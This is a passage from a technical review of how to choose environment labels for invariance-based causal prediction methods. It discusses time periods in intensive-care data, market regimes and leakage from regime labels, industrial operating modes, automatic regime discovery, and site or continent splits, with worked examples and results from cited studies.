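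Deep learning offers a different kind of test, in which the true causes are unknown and researchers check only whether a model trained on earlier periods works in a later one. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) is an early example, using MIMIC-IV, a public database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The studyRx divided adult intensive-care patients into four groups by date (2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019), with one admission per patient and 9,000 to 10,300 patients in each group.

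Neural networks predicted four outcomes from the records available four hours after admission: death in hospital within seven days, a remaining stay of more than three days, invasive ventilation within 24 hours and sepsis within seven days. Some of the prediction tasks excluded patients who already had the outcome.

Networks trained only on 2008–2010 data did worse on later patients, especially for sepsis, where AUROC was 0.090 lower in 2017–2019 than in the training period (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101).

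They then trained models on data from 2008–2016 and tested them on data from 2017–2019, comparing pooled training with five methods that use the year groups: IRM, CORAL, MMD, adversarial learning and GroupDRO. CORAL matches the means and covariances of the learned features across periods, and MMD matches the distributions of the predictions. Adversarial learning tries to learn features that a second network cannot use to identify the period. GroupDRO gives more weight to the period with the largest error. In a further experiment, CORAL, MMD and adversarial learning also received data from between 100 and 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without their outcomes.

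None of this helped much. AUROC differed from that of pooled training by −0.003 to 0.050. Some models were significantly better than pooled training and others significantly worse, but the paper describes all the differences as small. Training on more recent data helped more. Pooled training on 2008–2016 gained up to 0.049 over training on 2008–2010 alone, but was still up to 0.071 worse than a network trained on 2017–2019.

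Guo and colleagues restate the sepsis results for a group of 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with an alarm whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Missed cases (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, pooled | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
| 2008–2016, adversarial, plus 1,500 patients from 2017–2019 without outcomes | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
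| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

The networks trained on 2017–2019 often did better than the pooled ones, despite learning from fewer than half as many patients. This suggests that the relation between the records and the outcomes had changed. If so, the time label violates the condition that invariance methods need. The evidence is indirect, because new kinds of records could have a similar effect.

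The split was also poorly suited to IRM. Three training periods can rule out at most two unstable features under the linear theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues, and a hospital record has thousands of features. Each period mixes three years of changing practice, and the researchers could not use shorter periods because MIMIC-IV disguises dates to protect patients and reveals only the three-year group. They chose the strength of each penalty using patients from 2014–2016, a period that also supplied training data, so the selection did not favor penalties that helped only in unseen periods. The chosen penalties were usually too weak to have much effect, but stronger ones did not improve performance either, so weak penalties cannot fully explain the lack of improvement.

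### Newer studies of change over time

ICP and IRM ignore the order of the periods. Swapping the labels of 2008–2010 and 2014–2016 would not change the results. Much recent work on prediction over time instead uses the order to estimate how a model will change.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested whether a sequence of past models can yield a better model for the future. They either averaged the parameters of past models or extended the latest change in the parameters, on six tasks that included news summarization, land use in satellite images and yearbook photographs. No method consistently beat the unchanged latest model. Shrinking all the latest model's parameters slightly toward zero was the only change that never made performance noticeably worse. Their explanation, which also applies to invariance methods, is that the future can differ from the past in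 any way unless we make assumptions about how the data-generating process evolves.

*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) reports better results for LoTiC, a method that models how the data evolve. LoTiC ranked first in nine of ten comparisons on real data, and its error on yearbook photographs was 20.5% to 37.8% lower than the strongest competitor's. These results do not directly contradict those of Madaan and colleagues, who allowed only saved models, and no past data, for constructing the new model. Neither study compares IRM with pooled training on time blocks, so neither refutes the MIMIC-IV result.

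Recent clinical studies show that performance can fall sharply over time, but they seldom isolate the cause. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* predicts which hospital infections resist all available antibiotics. Its model scored an AUROC of 0.924 in cross-validation on 2020–2023 data but 0.586 on patients from 2024. The 2024 data covered only 60 patients, and the share of resistant infections had fallen from 75.7% to 37.6%.

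The failure of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, is similarly hard to interpret. According to *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Epic developed the model on data from 2013–2015, and it performed worse than expected and raised many false alarms at Michigan Medicine in 2018–2019. The hospital and the time period both differed from those in the development data, so the failure cannot be attributed to time alone.

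Some models still predict well on data from later years. SleepFM, the model described in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, was trained on sleep recordings made before 2020 and predicted later disease in Stanford patients from 2020 onward. It scored 0.83 for death and dementia and 0.80 for heart failure, where 1 is perfect. It uses broad pretraining and no invariance penalty.

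Splitting by time period can also miss the changes that most affect a model's error. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) compares models that forecast how intensive-care patients will progress. One model had an error of 8.93 on patients like those in its training data and 8.92 on patients from a different era. Its error was higher on patients who received a different intensity of treatment, at 12.15 for vasopressors and 11.60 for sedatives. Several other models showed the same pattern.

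Splitting these records by era would have given an invariance method little difference between environments to use. Methods such as FOIL try to avoid this problem by inferring the periods during training. The records differ much more by drug intensity than by era, but doctors adjust doses to how a patient is doing, so dose may be an effect of earlier values of the outcome. This makes drug intensity much harder to justify as an environment label for ICP, though it works well for testing a finished model.

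## Splitting by market regime or operating mode

A regime is a state in which a system's behavior stays roughly the same, such as a calm market or a machine running at a fixed speed. Unlike a calendar year, a regime can recur. The next turbulent market may resemble earlier ones, so differences between past regimes are more likely to matter again than differences between past years. A machine's controller often logs the speed setting, which the analyst can use as a label. Market regimes have no such record, so the analyst has to compute them from data, usually prices.

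Splitting by recurring regimes can also hide a problem that splitting by calendar blocks would expose. In the earlier example of a hospital with steadily rising funding, the intercepts for the two decades differed by 1.6, which exposed the false relation between testing X and recovery Y. If the hospital instead alternates between two regimes from year to year and the analyst splits by regime, both regimes span almost the whole range of funding, so the slope is about 0.89 in each and the intercepts differ by only 0.05. Mean recovery differs slightly between the regimes, so a test would usually reject the empty set with about 600 records per regime, but rejecting {X} would require about 10,000 records per regime. Between those sample sizes, ICP would often report X as a cause of Y, although X has no effect. Comparing early and late episodes of the same regime would reveal the trend.

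### How analysts label market regimes

Analysts label market regimes in four common ways.

| Label | How the analyst makes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar block | Month, quarter or year | One block can contain several market states |
| Volatility threshold | Recent price swings above or below a cut-off | The window may include the returns to be predicted |
| Hidden Markov model | Estimated probability of an unobserved state | The usual estimates use later returns |
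| Policy or crisis date | An announced decision or a known event | The event may act on Y, or returns may define its dates |

*RegimeFolio* (2025) uses volatility to divide the market into regimes, then forecasts returns sector by sector and adjusts its portfolio to the regime. It reports reducing forecasting errors by 15–20%. Most regime methods in finance similarly adapt a model to the current state. An invariance method instead uses the same regime labels to find relations that do not depend on the state.

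A hidden Markov model assumes that the market moves between a few unobserved states z, each with its own average return and volatility:

$$y_t=\mu_{z_t}+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,\sigma_{z_t}^2),\qquad P(z_t=j\mid z_{t-1}=i)=A_{ij}.$$

The matrix A holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. *KASPER* (2025) describes one such model, by Guidolin and Timmermann, with four states: crash, slow growth, bull market and recovery.

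If an analyst refits the model every day so as to use only past data, the best number of states may change, and today's state 1 may be yesterday's state 2. *Explainable Regime Aware Investing* (2026) chooses the number of states by how well they predict, and matches each newly estimated state to the most similar stored template. The paper calls its procedure "strictly causal", meaning only that it uses no future data, not that it deals with cause and effect.

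An analyst can look up policy dates, but a policy may act on the outcome itself, as the Swiss National Bank's minimum exchange rate did. Crisis dates are more doubtful because people often set the start and end of a crash by when prices fell and recovered.

### Labels computed from the returns being predicted

Computing regime labels from the returns that the model has to predict splits the data on the outcome. The earlier split at Y = 0 distorted the intercepts, and splitting by the volatility of those returns distorts the slopes.

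Let X be the day's return on the whole market and Y = X + noise the return on one stock, with both X and the noise independent from day to day and of variance 1. Volatility never changes in this example. Suppose the analyst nevertheless calls a day turbulent if the absolute value of Y is above its median. If v is the variance of Y within a group of days, the slope of Y on X in that group is

$$\frac{v/2}{v/4+1/2}=\frac{2v}{v+2}.$$

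Over all days v is 2, which gives the true slope of 1. On calm days v is 0.29 and the slope falls to 0.25, while on turbulent days v is 3.71 and the slope rises to 1.30. ICP would then reject the true cause because the labelling made the slopes differ.

Averaging over more days reduces the distortion but does not remove it. If the label is the stock's volatility over 20 days, including the day to be predicted, the slopes are 0.86 and 1.11, whereas both are 1 if the window ends the day before.

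Hidden Markov labels have the same problem in a less visible form. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) describes a simulated market with two states, whose annual volatilities are 10% and 30%. The market stays in its current state from one day to the next with probability 0.98, and the average return is zero in both. Suppose the market was certainly calm yesterday and falls by 1.9% today, three times the usual daily move in the calm state. The probability that today belongs to the turbulent state depends on which returns the analyst uses:

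| Returns used | Probability that today is turbulent |
|---|---|
| Up to yesterday | 2% |
| Up to today | 27% |
| Up to tomorrow, which brings no change in price | 12% |
| Up to tomorrow, which brings another 1.9% fall | 83% |

Statisticians call the last two estimates smoothed because they use data from both sides of the date. They are the best way to describe the past. But with a cut-off at 50%, tomorrow's return determines whether today counts as calm or turbulent, so if Y is tomorrow's return, the label is partly an effect of Y. In this example, the label indicates only the size of tomorrow's move. If the states also differ in average return, as a crash and a recovery do, a smoothed label indicates the move's likely direction too.

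The simulated market is useful for finding such errors because its past returns contain no information about the direction of the next one. If a method seems to predict that direction, the cause must be a leak, a faulty normalization or chance. To avoid the leak, the analyst should compute each day's label from earlier returns and estimate the model's parameters from earlier data.

A regime label can be unsuitable even if it has no leak. If a stock's own noise grows in turbulent markets, the regime affects Y directly, and ICP's residual test rejects every set of predictors.

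### Large American stocks from 2018 to 2021

Gu and colleagues tested an invariance method on daily stock returns of the large companies in the S&P 100 index. They explained the returns of each of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group, using the previous day's returns of all 100 stocks and the same day's returns of the other 99. Because same-day returns aren't known in advance, this tests stability rather than a trading strategy.

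The method, invariance-guided regularization, avoids ICP's search through all subsets. It chooses the coefficients β that minimize

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{e}\mathbb{E}\big[(Y^e-X^e\beta)^2\big]+\gamma\sum_j w_j\,|\beta_j|,$$

where |𝓔| is the number of environments. To find the weight w_j, the method looks at every set of at most k predictors that includes predictor j, and measures how much the set's best coefficients differ between environments. The smallest difference becomes the weight. A predictor that belongs to some stable set therefore escapes the penalty. With k = 2, the method would keep X2 for hospitals A and B in the three-variable example, because the pair {X1, X2} is stable there, and would penalize it once hospital C is added. At γ = 0 the method is pooled least squares, and a larger γ removes the least stable predictors first. A second penalty on all coefficients handles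 the large number of predictors.

The data cover 800 trading days from August 2018. Days 1–100 and 101–200 are the two training environments, days 201–400 are used to choose the penalties, and the remaining days form four test blocks of 100 days each. Gu and colleagues based the training split on an earlier analysis of S&P 100 data. *Discovering Mixtures of Structural Causal Models from Time Series Data* (2023) had assigned periods in those data to two causal graphs. That assignment used the returns of all the stocks, including the two outcomes, so the split was not independent of Y. This dependence can do less harm with equal blocks of 100 days than it could if the split followed the estimated regimes day by day.

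The paper gives only the month in which its data start, August 2018, so the test period may or may not include the crash of March 2020. American stocks fell from February 19 to March 23, 2020. If the data start on August 1, the first test day is about March 5, so the crash begins in the validation block and its worst days fall in the first test block. If the data start at the end of August, testing begins in early April and the whole decline lies in the validation block. Either way, Gu and colleagues chose the penalties using at least the beginning of the crash, so it was not entirely new to the tuned models.

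They repeated the analysis 100 times, each time drawing 90 days from each training block. The table gives the average R² in the worst test block, plus or minus the standard deviation over the repetitions. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting a return of zero, and negative values are worse.

| Method | American Tower | Simon Property |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance-guided regularization | 0.131 ± 0.074 | 0.048 ± 0.039 |
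| PCMCI+ (predictors chosen by causal discovery) | 0.051 ± 0.075 | −0.057 ± 0.041 |
| Causal Dantzig | −0.150 ± 0.296 | −0.006 ± 0.072 |
| Anchor regression / Lasso | −0.199 ± 0.097 | −0.018 ± 0.021 |
| DRIG (related to anchor regression) | −0.553 ± 0.309 | −0.201 ± 0.099 |

The fourth row is effectively the pooled baseline. Gu and colleagues subtracted each block's mean from all variables, so anchor regression has almost no differences in means to penalize and nearly coincides with Lasso (ordinary least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficients). Invariance-guided regularization clearly outperformed this baseline on both stocks. Using k = 1 or k = 3 instead of 2 changed its scores by at most 0.012.

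Gu and colleagues also examined why the other methods failed. They selected predictors for American Tower with Lasso and refitted the regression on the third test block. The coefficients differed drastically from those in training, and the two 100-day training blocks contained little evidence that such changes could occur.

The result covers two stocks and one period of market history. The standard deviations measure how the scores vary when the same 200 training days are resampled, not how they would vary in another decade. The predictors surely share hidden causes with the outcome, since news about interest rates moves many stocks on the same day, so the coefficients should not be read as causal effects.

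### InvariantStock

*InvariantStock* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses many more environments. It splits the data by calendar, with each month of each year as one environment, although its stated aim is to handle changing market conditions. The Chinese training data run from May 1995 to December 2016, which is 260 months, and the American data from January 1990 to December 2018.

The method chooses features F from the last 20 days of data on each stock so that

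$$H(Y\mid F)=H(Y\mid F,E),$$

where H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that remains about Y. This is the usual invariance condition, with the date as the environment label. A neural network switches each feature on or off. Two further networks predict returns from the selected features, and only one of them also receives the date. Training adjusts the switches to make the two predictions agree. A reconstruction penalty discourages the first network from discarding too much. Only the network without the date makes the final predictions, so it doesn't matter that future years are absent from training.

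When the whole market falls in a month, this method has difficulty because, unless the features capture the fall, the date predicts returns and the condition fails. Part of the training objective is less sensitive to this, because it rewards ranking stocks correctly on the same day, and a fall common to all stocks doesn't change their ranking.

Cao and colleagues built InvariantStock on the forecasting model FactorVAE and tested it on Chinese stocks from January 2020 to October 2022 and on American stocks from January 2021 to January 2024. DoubleAdapt is a method that adapts to market changes. The correlations are between predicted and actual returns, and between their ranks.

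| Market and method | Correlation | Rank correlation | Simulated annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, InvariantStock | 0.058 | 0.101 | 83% |
| China, DoubleAdapt | 0.038 | 0.071 | 17% |
| China, FactorVAE | 0.033 | 0.045 | 1% |
| United States, InvariantStock | 0.009 | 0.002 | 58% |
| United States, DoubleAdapt | 0.011 | −0.013 | 32% |
| United States, FactorVAE | 0.009 | −0.003 | 10% |

On the Chinese data, the correlations are higher than those of competing methods, and the test set included 1,386 stocks that were absent from training. On the American data, the predictions were almost unrelated to actual returns. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the data. The method mostly kept company fundamentals and dropped prices in China, but the American dataset contained only six features, all based on prices and trading volume.

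The simulated profits are much weaker evidence than the correlations. A return of 58% a year in the American market is hard to attribute to a rank correlation of 0.002. The profits also depend heavily on which few stocks rank highest. When Cao and colleagues replaced the on-off switches with continuous weights, the correlations in the Chinese market hardly changed, but the largest loss from a peak rose from 19% to 48%.

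The comparison with FactorVAE does not isolate the contribution of the environments either, because InvariantStock also has feature selection, a ranking objective and extra weight on stocks with large price changes. Training a version with randomly shuffled dates would show how much of the gain comes from the split. Cao and colleagues suggest trying market conditions, asset types or regions as environments. They also warn that, when confounders are unobserved, the method may discard useful features to keep its predictions stable.

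### Operating modes in plants and machines

Industrial data often come with better labels because the control system usually records the operating mode, which may be a speed, a load or a production scheme. In *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems*, a review of about 200 studies, Han, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute operating modes to changes in production demand, process adjustments and the external environment.

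Whether a recorded mode can define environments depends on why it changed. In *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems*, Takeuchi, Nishino and colleagues (2019) studied a favorable case, an air conditioner that switches between heating and cooling as its surroundings change. A refrigerant leak is generally unrelated to the mode. The leak is hard to measure during operation, so they estimated it from temperatures, pressures and compressor speed, using laboratory tests in which the leak was known.

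Here the sensors respond to the leak, so the predictors are effects of the outcome, and the relation differs between modes. In the laboratory data, one regression for both modes explained 84% of the variation, while separate regressions explained 91% for heating and 96% for cooling. But on two installed units, the leak estimated by the separate regressions jumped whenever the mode switched, by an average of 0.56 in one unit and 0.73 in the other, which can look like a sudden fault.

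Because the mode does not act on the outcome, Takeuchi and colleagues required the two regressions to give the same leak immediately before and after a switch. This removed most of the error. When they learned the constraint from one unit and tested it on the other, the average jumps fell to 0.10 and 0.21, though the laboratory fit worsened somewhat, to 85–89%. The method relied on physical knowledge about what stays constant at a switch and did not need a penalty for invariance across modes.

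### When product quality changes the mode

Operating mode is a less suitable way to split factory data when the outcome is product quality. Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* that plants must continuously monitor and control the variables that indicate quality. If a controller slows the line when quality drops, the mode is an effect of quality. An analyst who then labels a whole shift by its final mode and predicts quality during that shift has split the data on the outcome.

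Using the mode at the start of each hour avoids that error but can leave another. Suppose quality is Y = X + noise, where X is the purity of the raw material and varies independently from hour to hour. The noise has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive hours. The controller runs the line fast if quality was above zero in the last hour, and slowly otherwise. Speed has no effect on quality. The slope of Y on X is 1 in both modes, but the intercepts are 0.28 and −0.28, because high quality in the last hour makes positive noise more likely in this one. Since the intercepts differ, ICP would reject purity as a cause.

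Adding the last hour's quality and purity to the regression removes the difference. But the last hour's quality also completely determines the mode, so every set of predictors passes and ICP identifies no causal predictors. The split is useful only if the mode also changes for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the arrival of a large order. If operators react to something they do not record, such as an unusual noise, the regression cannot correct for it.

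### When faults occur mostly in one mode

Another difficulty arises when one mode has far more faults than another. Suppose a vibration pattern appears in 80% of faulty records and 10% of healthy ones, at any speed. If 20% of the records at high speed are faulty, a high-speed record with the pattern has a 67% chance of being faulty. If 2% of the records at low speed are faulty, the chance is 14%. The sensor responds to faults in the same way in both modes, but the distribution of Y given X differs, so ICP and IRM would reject the pattern.

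If the fault rates differ only because of how the data were collected, the analyst can weight the records so that half are faulty in each mode. The chance is then 89% at both speeds, and the analyst can adjust the finished model to the true fault rate. Alternatively, the analyst can look for features that have the same distribution in every mode among records with the same fault, as Bounos and colleagues did for patients with the same disease.

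Methods that match the overall distribution of features across modes, such as CORAL and MMD, make the problem worse. If 20% of the records are faulty in one mode and 2% in another, a feature that identifies faults must have different distributions in the two modes. Forcing the distributions to match removes information about faults. If one mode contains no faults at all, the data cannot show which features of the faulty records come from the fault and which from the mode.

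### A gearbox at different speeds and loads

Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis*, avoided unequal fault rates by testing a gearbox in a laboratory. Each of two training modes contained the same number of records for a healthy gearbox and for three types of fault. The modes differed in speed (2,000 and 1,500 revolutions per minute) in one experiment and in load (20 and 15 newton-meters) in the other. The models received only vibration signals, not the mode.

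Changes in speed are harder to handle than changes in load, which mainly affect the strength of the vibration, because changes in speed shift the frequencies in the signal. A damaged tooth on the input shaft comes into contact about 33 times a second at the higher speed and 25 times at the lower one.

The researchers trained a neural network with meta-learning for domain generalization. At each step, this method updates the network on some modes and checks whether the update also helps on the others, so with two modes it learns from one and checks on the other. They compared the complete network with a two-stage version, which kept the network's features but replaced its final classifier with a simpler one trained afterwards. In the tests, the gearbox moved from the first mode to the second and back, and a fault appeared during the second mode.

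Both versions were 100% accurate when the load changed, but when the speed changed, the two-stage version identified a broken tooth with 95% accuracy on average, compared with 80% for the complete network. Han and colleagues suggest that the original classifier had learned details specific to the training modes.

This fits a rule in the 2024 review that a single model for all modes suits modes that differ little and conditions not seen before, while separate models suit a few known modes that differ greatly and have plenty of data. Still, the gearbox experiment cannot show how much domain generalization contributed, because it did not include the same network trained on pooled data. The test also used the same modes as training, so only the transitions between them were new. The training samples overlap by 94%, so if they are consecutive, the 1,984 samples for each state come from only about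 ten seconds of vibration.

Engineers can sometimes remove the effect of speed before training. The 2024 review describes order tracking, which measures vibration per turn of the shaft instead of per second. The vibration from a tooth that makes contact once per turn then appears at the same place at every speed. Where such a correction exists, it accounts for the main difference between the modes, so the network doesn't have to learn it from two examples.

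### Finding regimes and causal graphs together

If nobody has recorded the regimes, an algorithm can try to find them along with the causal relations in each. In Zan, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series*, a regime is a set of time points with one causal graph, and it may recur. The analyst must specify the number of regimes. Their algorithm, RCBNB-MB, has four steps:

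1. Assign the time points to regimes at random.
2. Estimate a causal graph from the time points in each regime.
3. In each regime, learn to predict every variable from its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects.
4. Move each time point to the regime that predicts all its variables best, and return to step 2.

The algorithm limits how often the regime can change and how small a regime can be. It starts from many random assignments and keeps the best result, because it isn't guaranteed to reach the right answer. The method also assumes that the regime accounts for all hidden confounding.

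In simulations with six variables, 600 time points and two regimes, RCBNB-MB put about eight points in the wrong regime. Its graphs were less accurate, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 means every causal arrow is correct. Another variant misplaced only one or two points, but its graphs scored 0.57, so finding the regimes doesn't ensure that the graphs are right. Zan and colleagues also applied the algorithm to 2,100 minutes of data from a computer system that behaved abnormally for about 100 minutes. The algorithm located the abnormal period well, but its graph for normal operation scored only 0.53. When they asked for three regimes instead of two, the prediction error fell from 3.56 to 3.02, although an expert recognized only two. The extra regime appeared at the boundary between those two.

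Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Context-Specific Causal Graph Discovery with Unobserved Contexts*, show that finding regimes before causal graphs can give worse results on larger datasets. Suppose X and Y are unrelated in one regime, Y = X + noise in another, and the algorithm randomly misplaces some records from the second regime into the first. If misplaced records make up 5% of the first regime, about 3,300 records in that regime are enough for an 80% chance of finding a false relation. If they make up 1%, it takes about 80,000. Collecting more data helps only if the share of misplaced records falls fast enough as the dataset grows.

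Their second objection is that a regime describes the whole system, while changes often affect single relations. If ten relations can switch on and off independently, the system has 1,024 possible regimes. Rabel and Runge therefore directly test whether each relation is always present, always absent or present only some of the time. They also prove that no method can detect every kind of change from data alone.

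Regimes found by such algorithms are risky environments for ICP. RCBNB-MB assigns each time point to a regime based on how well that regime's model predicts all the variables, including Y, and it also uses values from the next time point. The regime label therefore depends on the noise in Y.

Regimes are unsuitable as environments if the causes of Y differ between them, even when the regimes are known perfectly. Suppose a server's response time Y depends on traffic X1 in normal operation, Y = X1 + noise, and on disk activity X2 during a fault, Y = X2 + noise. Regressing Y on both predictors gives coefficients of 1 and 0 in normal operation and 0 and 1 during a fault. If X1 and X2 are independent with variance 1 in both regimes, Y has the same distribution in both, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP identifies no causes. Pooled training on equal numbers of records from each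 regime gives both predictors a weight of 1/2, which is wrong in both regimes.

The analyst can instead study each regime separately and treat each occurrence of it as an environment. Three faults in different months, for example, may share the same causes of slow responses but differ in traffic and disk activity. The analyst can then find those causes by comparing the faults with each other, but not by comparing them with normal operation.

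## Splitting by location, site or institution

Records usually name the hospital, factory or country they come from, so splitting by place needs no estimation. Place also usually precedes the outcome. But if patients who deteriorate move to a larger hospital, and the analyst assigns them to environments by the hospital that discharged them, Y influences the environment label. Using the hospital of first admission avoids this. The harder problem is that places differ in many ways at once, and some of those differences affect Y.

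### What differs between places

| What differs | Useful variation | Acts on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Recorded traits, such as age | Unrecorded traits, such as frailty |
| Measurement and coding | Sites measure an effect of Y differently | Sites define or record Y differently |
| Treatment policy | The predictors include the treatment | The records omit the treatment |
| Local conditions | They change only recorded causes of Y | They reach Y by another route, as staffing can |

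Differences in measurement between sites can help or hurt, depending on which variable they affect. In the three-variable example, hospital C's poor equipment helped because it revealed that the relation between Y and its effect X2 is unstable. Suppose instead that a hospital has the same patients as A but records the cause X1 with an error of variance 1. The slope of Y on the recorded X1 is then 1/2 there and 1 in A, so the true cause fails the invariance test. The empty set still passes, so ICP reports no causes.

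The intensive-care databases that Londschien and colleagues combined contain several of these differences. Creatinine is typically 40–50% lower in the Chinese children's hospital than in the six databases used for most of the training. Age is a recorded predictor, so in principle this difference acts through X. But most of the databases exclude children, so a model has few young patients to learn from.

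The definition of the outcome also varies between databases. Londschien and colleagues define circulatory failure as high lactate together with low blood pressure or treatment to raise it. Two of the Chinese databases contain very few blood pressure readings, so patients there can count as healthy without a reading, while the other databases require a normal one. The database therefore directly affects the recorded Y. Predicting a lab value such as creatinine avoids this problem, but hospitals also differ in how often they order tests. If one hospital retests everyone and another retests only patients who seem to be getting worse, the second hospital's records are partly selected on Y.

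Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used a causal discovery algorithm to estimate which variables the hospital affects. They studied eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays at about 200 American hospitals that share one telehealth program. In the estimated graph, the hospital directly affected age, race, three of six vital signs and three of six lab values. It affected the remaining vital signs and lab values only through other variables. A hospital's region, size and teaching status explained some but not all of the variation. The database does not record patient load, budgets or the wealth of the local population, any of which could affect care and survival.

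### Hospitals, regions and clusters

The analyst also has to choose how large each environment should be. Londschien and colleagues treat each database as one environment, but their version of eICU covers 207 hospitals, the Chicago database 12 and the Salzburg database one. A penalty on eICU's average error does not capture differences between its hospitals.

Singh and colleagues compared two sizes of unit. They trained logistic regressions to predict death in hospital from the first day's data, then tested each model in the other units. A calibration slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

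| Unit | Patient stays sampled per unit | AUROC in other units (middle half of results) | Median calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest hospitals | 1,631 | 0.778–0.832 | 0.85 |
| Four US regions | 5,000 | 0.795–0.813 | 0.97 |

Regions look more alike than hospitals, but their samples are also larger. If about 7% of patients die, sampling error alone would give AUROC an interquartile range of roughly 0.035 across hospitals with 1,631 patients each and 0.020 across regions with 5,000. The observed ranges are 0.054 and 0.018, so the hospitals probably differ, while the regional scores vary no more than chance would produce. Larger samples also reduce overfitting, which could explain much of the improvement in calibration.

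Averaging over many hospitals may hide the differences an invariance method needs, as with the mixtures of hospitals A and B. The unit used to split the data should therefore match the level at which conditions change. Prescribing habits may vary by hospital or ward, and the weather by climate zone. Splitting by administrative borders suits changes in law or funding, but these changes often affect the outcome directly.

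Nearby places share influences, so their records are not independent. Suppose ten weather stations have errors with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. Their average is only as precise as the average of about 1.8 independent stations, and the average of a thousand such stations would be only as precise as that of about two. Testing a model at one station after training it on the neighbors can overstate how well it transfers, so holding out a whole region is a stricter test.

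Patients who share a hospital create the same problem. Suppose we compare two regions, each with four hospitals and 500 patients per hospital. The region has no effect on Y, but the hospitals' average residuals vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1 for individual patients. A 5% test of the difference between regions that treats all patients as independent will be significant about 42% of the time. Adding patients at each hospital raises this false positive rate, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only four hospitals per region. Treating each hospital's average as one observation restores the 5% error rate but gives the test much less power.

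An analyst with many small sites may want to group them into clusters. If no hospital acts on Y, grouping whole hospitals by characteristics that Y cannot influence, such as their number of beds, preserves ICP's guarantee, but grouping them by their outcomes does not. Suppose 40 hospitals have identical distributions with Y = X1 + noise, and the analyst compares the 20 with the highest average Y to the other 20. The upper group contains hospitals whose patients happened to do well, so the average noise is higher there, and ICP's residual test rejects the true cause about 90% of the time. Having more patients per hospital does not help, because the false difference shrinks only as fast as the test's margin of error. Ranking the hospitals by an earlier year's outcomes would solve the problem in this example.

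### Continents and national fertility rates

Heinze-Deml and colleagues used six continents (Africa, Asia, Europe, North America, South America and Oceania) as environments to study why fertility rates differ between countries and over time. Their United Nations data include nine possible causes: infant mortality, under-five mortality, education spending, exports, imports, GDP per capita, GDP growth, the female share of primary education and the share of people living in cities.

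In two of three candidate causal graphs, the continent affects fertility only through the predictors, so it is a valid environment label. The third graph also has an arrow directly from continent to fertility, which makes the label invalid.

Fertility does not determine a country's continent, so the continent label is not a descendant of Y. A direct effect of continent on fertility is harder to rule out. Attitudes to family size may differ between continents even where child mortality and income are the same, and the predictors do not include these attitudes because they are hard to measure. Heinze-Deml and colleagues mention that the model could allow a constant offset for each continent, which would account for a difference in average fertility but not for a difference in how fertility responds to child mortality.

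They also suggest time as an alternative label and describe an earlier study of Iran that relied on timing. Rapid economic growth began there in 1955, and fertility was measurably falling by 1959. New ideas about family life spread mostly from 1967 onward, too late to explain the start of the decline.

To allow for curved relations, Heinze-Deml and colleagues predicted quantiles of fertility from the pooled data and tested whether countries on some continents exceeded them more often than others. At the 10% level, they report three accepted sets:

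- under-five mortality
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

No variable is in all three, so ICP's usual output is empty. This happens because the two mortality rates are highly correlated and can stand in for each other. Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore also report "defining sets", the smallest sets that share at least one variable with every accepted set. One of them is {infant mortality, under-five mortality}. If the set of true causes is among the accepted sets, at least one of these two variables must be a cause, though the data cannot show which. As with ICP, this conclusion holds with a probability of at least 90% if the split and the test are valid.

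The other six defining sets each combine under-five mortality with one variable from the second accepted set and one from the third. They are less informative because they list more candidates.

The predicted effects follow the same pattern. Changing only one of the two mortality rates in Nigeria's 1993 data has no consistent effect on predicted fertility, because some accepted models omit that rate. When both rates rise together, every accepted model predicts higher fertility. Lowering both to the European average would reduce predicted fertility in most African countries.

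As a check, Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility in its countries changed from 1973 to 2008. The table gives the share of countries whose actual change fell within the predicted interval. The simple baseline predicts the average change on the other continents.

| Intended coverage | Nonlinear ICP | Random forest with all predictors | Average change elsewhere |
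|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 76% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 71% | 88% |
| 80% | 88% | 61% | 68% |
| 50% | 58% | 32% | 36% |

The random forest's intervals were clearly too narrow. ICP's intervals always reached the intended coverage, but wide intervals achieve coverage more easily, and ICP combines the intervals of all accepted models. At the 95% level, the simple baseline was just as well calibrated.

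The check also cannot show whether continent is a valid label. Because it concerns changes over time, any constant offset in the left-out continent would cancel. The confidence intervals use a time-series bootstrap to account for dependence between years, but similarities between neighboring countries are a separate problem. Heinze-Deml and colleagues stress that the results depend on having measured all the important causes, and present the study mainly as an illustration of the method.

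### Nine intensive-care databases

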